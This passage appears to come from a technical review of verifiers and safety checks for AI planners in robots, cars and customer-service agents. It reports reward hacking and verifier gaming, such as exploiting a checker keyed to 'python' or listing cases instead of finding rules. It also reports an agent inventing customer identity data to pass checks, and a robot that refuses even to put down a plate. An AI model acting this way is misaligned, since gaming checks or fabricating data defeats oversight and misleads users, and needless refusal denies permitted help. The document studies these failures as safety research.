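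In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 300 problems drawn from more than 30 types of planning task, with a language model checking each answer against a list of requirements. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark outside the training set, the share of plans that met every requirement rose from 28.9% to 46.9%, though the training set did include other travel problems. Training on an earlier batch of about 1,000 problems, with looser goals and more lenient checking, had brought no clear gain.

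The contrast suggests that variety and model size both help, though no experiment here tests their effects separately. Belcamino and colleagues caution that results from one small model and two unseen domains are not conclusive. The evidence on safety is even weaker, because neither their test nor the one with larger stacks included separate safety rules. A developer should assume that a trained proposer's safety record applies only to the domains, formats and problem sizes in its tests.

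### Training into the verifier's blind spots

Suppose a verifier checks the stove rule only in a plan's final state. It rejects Plan A but passes Plan C, in which the robot serves the soup and then returns to switch off the stove. The table shows what happens if fine-tuning removes the rejected plans and keeps the others in the same proportions to one another. The starting shares are invented.

| | Before training | After training |
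|---|---|---|
| Plan A (rejected) | 70% | 0% |
| Plan B (passed, safe) | 10% | 33% |
| Plan C (passed, unsafe) | 20% | 67% |
| Share that passes | 30% | 100% |
| Share that is safe | 10% | 33% |

Training makes the proposer safer, but by much less than the verdicts indicate, and the unsafe Plan C becomes more than three times as common. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because Plans B and C both receive the full reward.

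*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors, mostly in mathematics and code. Random errors mainly slow learning, and its speed is roughly proportional to *t* − *f*, the chance that a good answer passes minus the chance that a bad one does. In one study, a model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

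Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more harmful. In another study in the review, a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Such errors can also arise without anyone planting them. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models to find general rules, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the output classified each train correctly, so the trained models listed the trains one by one and passed without finding a rule.

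Training on a flawed verifier can also do little damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write code, using either about three tests per task or about a hundred. The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two versions scored within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs. The untrained model already wrote similar programs, and they did not become more common over 400 training steps. Longer training or a stronger model might give a different result.

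In both cases, the training reward alone would have been misleading. Developers also need to test the model on new tasks with a stronger or different verifier, and keep that verifier's verdicts out of training. For the kitchen, this held-out verifier could test the stove rule in every state and add a rule about toddlers. Developers should also avoid using it repeatedly to choose between versions of the model, because that would favor versions that benefit from its errors too.

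SafeGen-LLM and SLoSa have no such check on their rules. Each uses one set of formal rules to select training plans, assign rewards and judge safety in the final test. SLoSa also tested plans beyond these rules, on a real robot arm. Of 19 plans that the verifier accepted from the GRPO version, 5 failed because the arm placed blocks inaccurately or could not reach high enough.

### Using a verifier after training

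Both robot-planning studies also put their models into a loop with a verifier called SafePilot, which returns errors for revision.

| Proposer | Valid at first attempt | Valid with the loop | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 1% | 25% | 4.13 |
| Qwen3-14B, SafeGen-LLM | 95.5% | 97.5% | 1.16 |
| Llama-8B, untrained | 0% | 0.5% | 3.00 |
| Llama-8B, SLoSa fine-tuning | 62% | 68% | 1.74 |
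| Llama-8B, SLoSa with GRPO | 74% | 77.5% | 1.50 |

The loop could not make up for an untrained proposer. Training also reduced the text that Llama-8B generated per problem by about two thirds. After training, feedback corrected only a few more plans, but the verifier was still needed to stop the remaining faulty plans. Without it, 4.5% of SafeGen-LLM's plans and 26% of those from SLoSa's Llama-8B would have gone to the robot with an impossible action, a broken rule or an unmet goal.

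Keeping the training verifier is not always enough to block unsafe plans. In the kitchen example, it passes every plan the trained proposer writes. A second verifier that tests the stove rule in every state would reject two thirds of those plans.

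## When no plan passes or the world changes

A correct verdict can go out of date. Suppose Plan B passes, but after the robot has switched off the stove and picked up the pot, someone turns the burner back on. Going to the dining room would now break the stove rule. The system therefore has to keep checking after it releases a plan, and it needs a safe action ready in case a check fails.

### Checking again during execution

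The simplest method is to recheck the rest of the plan from the latest observed state. Before the robot leaves the kitchen, VAL would check the two remaining actions from a state in which the stove is on, and would reject them. The proposer could then add a step to turn the stove off.

VAL does this in a fraction of a second, but a language model acting as the judge is much slower. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6 Luna took about 20 seconds per check, and a task for their robot arm needed ten or more. They switched to "decision models", which return a score for a fixed question instead of writing text. With these, the checks added only 1.7% to the average running time.

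Their system checks safety at three points, using current camera images each time, so the planner never has lasting permission to move the arm. It checks the user's instruction, then each proposed movement, and it pauses a long movement for another check just before the gripper opens or pours. In one test, the robot has to put a dumbbell into a laundry basket, and a cat jumps into the basket during the lift. Any approval given before the lift doesn't account for the cat, but a check just before the gripper opens can still prevent the harm. The system pauses only for gripper opening and pouring, so it can miss other dangers that arise partway through a long movement.

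### A fallback has to work from the present state

Stopping is the most common fallback, but it is not always safe. If the kitchen robot freezes while the soup is heating, the soup will eventually boil over. Switching the burner off and staying put is a better fallback, but the robot can only do this if it is in the kitchen. Before each step, the system therefore has to make sure that a fallback will still be available afterward.

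Control engineers do this with a *predictive safety filter*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, developed for controllers that learn by trial and error. The filter accepts a proposed action from any source, including a person. It then searches for a backup plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a set of safe final states:

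minimize ‖*u* − *u*₀‖, subject to *x*ᵢ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ) and *x*_N ∈ *S*

Here *u* is the proposed action, *u*₀ is the first action of the backup plan, *f* is the world model, *N* is the horizon and *S* is the set of safe final states. Every state and action in the backup plan must also stay within its limits. If the proposed action can begin a backup plan, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest action that can.

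The car from the earlier example is again approaching a fallen tree at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². This time the tree is 70 metres away, and the proposer's plan is to keep the same speed. The table shows what the filter does each second.

| Second | Speed | Distance to the tree | If the car keeps its speed | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m/s | 70 m | 50 m left, 40 m needed to stop | Keep the speed |
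| 2 | 20 m/s | 50 m | 30 m left, 40 m needed | Brake at 2.4 m/s² |
| 3 | 17.6 m/s | 31.2 m | 13.6 m left, 31 m needed | Brake at 5 m/s² |

The filter also stores its last backup plan. If it can't find a new one at a later step, it follows the rest of the stored plan and then keeps the brakes on.

A simpler version, model predictive shielding, uses one fixed backup action. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains that the method simulates the backup from the state the proposed action would produce, and applies the backup immediately if the simulation breaks a rule. This would suit the kitchen, where the backup could be switching off the burner and staying there.

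Both methods rely on the world model. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car in the table will hit the tree. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for uncertainty by tightening the limits, so that the real car stays within them with a chosen probability. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) covers the case where an unexpected disturbance has left the filter without a solution. Its method allows temporary violations of the limits but penalizes them, and it steers the system back towards states in which the filter works again, though it cannot undo a collision that happens in the meantime.

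### AutoAgent0's recovery loop

*AutoAgent0*, the driving system that uses an adapted PDM score as its verifier, has a richer response than braking. It works around an existing driving network without retraining it:

1. A separate detector lists the objects around the car.
2. The driving network proposes trajectories, and the verifier scores them. The best one that passes goes to the controller.
3. If none passes, a vision-language model looks at the front-camera images and the reasons for rejection. It picks from a library of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, or reversing and then passing an obstacle.
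4. Ordinary software generates versions of that manoeuvre with different speeds and distances, and the verifier checks them.
5. If they all fail, the model receives the new reasons and picks again, up to three times in all. After that, the car brakes.

During a recovery manoeuvre, simpler checks monitor for new hazards and for a car that has stopped making progress. The final braking does not have to pass the verifier, so the design assumes that braking is always safe.

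The main tests used Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 200 simulated routes in 100 pairs. One route in each pair is ordinary, and the other contains something unfamiliar, such as a wall painted to look like a road. A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without a collision, a traffic violation or a timeout. Driving too slowly and straying outside the route's lanes do not count against it.

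The researchers added the parts one at a time to a driving network called SparseDriveV2.

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better scene information too | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres too (full system) | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with true scene data | 90.3% | 0.110 |

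Used alone, the verifier prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but success fell slightly. It could reject a dangerous trajectory but could only replace it with braking, so a car could avoid a crash and still fail to reach its destination.

Recovery manoeuvres got more cars moving again. With them, the full system completed about 9 more routes in every 100 than the version that only brakes, but it also had about 9 more collisions. The version that only brakes is the better choice if a collision is worse than a car that stops and needs help. Both versions are much safer than the driving network alone.

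Weaker driving networks gained most from the full system. UniAD's success rose from 32.0% to 69.0%, while BridgeDrive's rose from 85.0% to 90.3%.

### Choosing the next manoeuvre

A second experiment varied what happens when no trajectory passes.

| Response | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Random manoeuvre | 73.0% | 0.210 |
| Manoeuvre chosen by the model | 77.0% | 0.125 |
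| The same, with a search over speeds and distances | 77.3% | 0.200 |
| Up to three attempts, without feedback | 77.3% | 0.125 |
| Up to three attempts, with feedback | 83.4% | 0.145 |

A random manoeuvre was worse than braking on both measures, so having more options helps only if the system chooses well. Feedback raised success by six points over the same number of plain retries. The difference in collisions was about four over 200 routes, which could easily be chance.

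Part of the gain may come from an extra rule rather than from the feedback itself. In the version with feedback, the model could not choose the same type of manoeuvre again after a rejection, but the plain retries had no such rule. A fairer test would apply the rule to both versions.

The choice of model mattered less. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 both reached 83.4%, and Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller open model, reached 80.5% with more collisions. In one example, a vehicle blocked the road. Qwen kept misjudging its movement and ran out of time after a collision. Opus reversed to make room and then passed on the right.

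The researchers also tried several older safety methods on 160 of the routes, and all of them lowered the success rate. The driving network alone completed 63.8%. Adding rules that trigger braking when another road user is too close reduced this to 55.6%, and adding a controller that only adjusts speed reduced it to 48.8%. *AutoAgent0* reached 83.8%. However, the comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage, because a correction took effect only if it scored higher than the original trajectory, and the score rewards progress. When animals crossed the road in one run, the distance rules called for braking, but the original trajectory scored higher and the car later hit something.

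### When the verifier's picture of the scene is wrong

The verifier checks trajectories against a list of detected objects. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the verifier can pass a dangerous trajectory, and if the detector reports an object that isn't there, the car may brake unnecessarily. Better scene information fixed both kinds of error, which is why it raised success by 14 points and halved collisions.

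*AutoAgent0* checks for such errors by comparing its detections with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. A detection with too few laser returns might be false, and a cluster of returns with no matching detection might be an object the detector missed. The system can send these cases to a vision-language model, which labels each one "keep", "drop" or "uncertain". A wrong "drop" is dangerous because it removes a real obstacle from the list, and the verifier can then approve a trajectory that goes through it.

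The researchers also trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles on several thousand labelled frames from the same simulator, so the benefit may be smaller outside that simulator. Without these detectors, the full system still raised SparseDriveV2's success rate from 48.8% to 63.6% on NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark.

When the verifier received the simulator's true data, success on Fail2Drive rose from 83.4% to 90.3%. The paper concludes that perception is the main remaining bottleneck. Perception is the largest bottleneck the experiments identified, but true data fixed fewer than half of the failures. Perception may also have contributed to the other failures, because the driving network still planned from its own cameras.

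### Waiting for a slow model

The table shows how long each part of *AutoAgent0* typically took.

| Part | Median time |
|---|---|
| Driving network proposes trajectories | 0.40 s |
| Detector finds objects | 0.30 s |
| Verifier checks a batch of trajectories | 0.08 s |
| Software searches for a version of the manoeuvre | 0.47 s |
| Claude Opus 5 chooses a manoeuvre | 4.7 s |

At 36 km/h, a car travels 47 metres in 4.7 seconds. One in 20 of Opus's answers took more than 6.4 seconds, enough time for the car to travel 64 metres. These delays did not affect the test results, because the simulator paused while the model was working. The paper acknowledges that the safety gains do not show that the system would protect a real car during such a delay. Even ordinary planning on the test's shared computers was too slow for real driving, because the car replanned 20 times per simulated second but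 each proposal took 0.4 seconds of real time.

A real vehicle needs a way to stay safe while it waits. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, combined a fast alarm with a slow language model for this purpose. A small model turns each observation into a list of numbers, **e**, and compares it with stored observations from normal operation. The anomaly score is

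*s* = −max cos(**e**, **e**ᵢ)

where the maximum is over the stored observations **e**ᵢ. The score is low if the robot has met something similar before. This check runs 20 times per second on a small onboard computer, 357 times faster than querying GPT-4 over the internet.

If the score is too high, a larger model decides whether the anomaly is dangerous and, if so, which recovery plan to follow. Suppose a delivery drone detects burning debris on its landing pad. While the model decides, the controller keeps the drone within reach of both the pad and an alternative site, such as a field. It does this for *K* time steps, where *K* is the longest the model should take to answer.

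The guarantee no longer holds if the answer takes longer than *K* steps, which can happen over a poor connection, and it does not cover hazards that don't trigger the alarm. Keeping every option open can also be restrictive. *AutoAgent0* adapted the method to Fail2Drive, and the adapted version completed only 48.8% of the routes. Adding *AutoAgent0*'s own library of manoeuvres raised this to 61.3%, still slightly less than the driving network completed alone.

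### Safe success rate

The experiments above show why a safety system needs more than a count of prevented violations. The safe success rate also takes finished tasks into account. For *n* tasks, it is

SSR = (1/*n*) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)

where successᵢ is 1 if the system finished task *i*, and violationᵢ is 1 if it broke a safety rule at any point during that task. The table applies this to three imaginary kitchen robots with 100 errands each.

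| Robot | Finished | Broke a rule | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Breaks the stove rule on errands that it finishes | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Breaks the stove rule only on errands that it fails | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The last two robots have the same success rate and the same violation rate, but one finishes far more errands safely. In general, if a system succeeds on a share *R* of tasks and breaks a rule on a share *V*, its safe success rate can be anywhere from *R* − *V* (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of *R* and 1 − *V*. Researchers therefore have to count safe successes directly.

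*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for neural networks that control simulated robot arms directly from camera images. Fifteen of the networks succeeded on more than 90% of tabletop tasks, yet each broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke a rule. Some of the rules are so strict that pushing a nearby object more than 5 millimetres counts as a violation, so many of these runs would have done no real damage.

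A robot-control service called the Dream API had the opposite problem. Zhu and colleagues recorded no harm in 39 simulated runs, but the robot usually failed to finish, so only 28.2% of runs were both safe and successful. In one test, after the user mentioned a peanut allergy, the robot refused even to put down a plate.

The safe success rate also counts both crashes and harmless stops as failures, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The full version of *AutoAgent0* has nearly three times as many collisions as the version that only brakes, yet it has a higher safe success rate. A report on a safety system should give the rate of harm as well.

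### The verifier tax

The best-known evidence that blocking unsafe actions may not produce safe results comes from software agents. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to look up and change orders. It must confirm the customer's identity first, get explicit approval before any irreversible change, and never invent data such as an account number.

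The researchers ran 2,970 episodes. In some, the agent acted directly, while in others the same model also served as a planner and a verifier, which could reject each action before it happened. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through. The table compares agents without a verifier to those whose verifier had the full safety rules.

| Model and task | Success, no verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Success, with verifier | Safe success, with verifier |
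|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

With GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, the verifier reportedly blocked 94.1% of unsafe actions, but safe success stayed below 5% in every row. A third version, whose verifier lacked the full rules, reached 5.3% in one setting.

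Safe success was already close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier left it unchanged or raised it slightly, so these results don't show that the verifier ruined the agents' work. The agents never finished more than 28.7% of the tasks, safely or not.

The main cause of unsafe success was invented information. When a customer was reluctant to give personal details, one agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task without identifying the customer. A verifier that only reads text has trouble determining whether an account number came from the customer, came from the database or was invented by the agent.

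This may also explain the 94.1% interception rate, which is otherwise hard to reconcile with the table. In the same setting, nearly every success still contained a violation that the verifier let through. Sah and colleagues identified violations with a separate audit program, so that rate probably leaves out invented details that the verifier did not recognize.

After a rejection, agents also failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of cases, and instead repeated themselves or stalled. More attempts would hardly have helped, since an agent that failed three times usually received the same objection each time. The rule that let the third proposal through also had little effect, because only 28 episodes reached the limit.

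The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Agents with a verifier processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, although part of that increase came from the added planner. Sah and colleagues suggest that ordinary software could check for invented details more reliably and with less computation by rejecting any identifier that did not appear earlier in the session, but they did not test this.

Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax the most consequential finding in their review, but they rate its certainty Very Low and note that it comes from this one study, which nobody has replicated. The study's two models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may recover better from a rejection.

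### Evidence from newer models

Zhu and colleagues' robot-arm experiments suggest the opposite. The researchers tested stronger models on 92 simulated tasks, with three runs each, and judged the outcomes by hand. Refusing a harmful instruction in time counted as a safe success.

| Planner | Harm, alone | Harm, with checks | Safe success, alone | Safe success, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0.0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
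| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

Harm fell and safe success rose for all four, so checking actions does not have to reduce useful work. The planners were much better at their tasks than those in the customer-service study, and the checks used camera images as well as text. The planners also received the same written safety rules as the checks. Zhu and colleagues did not test the rules and the checks separately, so some of the improvement may come from telling the planners what was dangerous.

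On a real robot arm, four of the five planners tested each caused no harm in 13 runs with the checks and safely completed 11. Thirteen harmless runs are still compatible with a true harm rate of about 21%. The two tasks that none of the four completed were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing a person a small knife. The models rarely declined such tasks in simulation, but with a real person present they often refused to start or moved the knife away without handing it over.

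Newer software agents still act before they have the information they need. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested agents on cases where they must establish certain facts before taking an important action. The best combination of model and software got 97.7% of cases right when it only had to make the decision, but between 60% and 66% when it also had to investigate and act. The benchmark did not test a verifier, but the result suggests that agents still have the weakness that led to the invented account numbers.

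Li and colleagues point out that a result obtained with a safety check reflects both the model and the check, and they recommend reporting how often the check intervened. Their example is DroneServer, which blocks commands that would take a drone outside a permitted zone. The drone never left the zone in 110 simulated trials designed to make it leave. The model declined 48 of the commands, and the server blocked the other 62.
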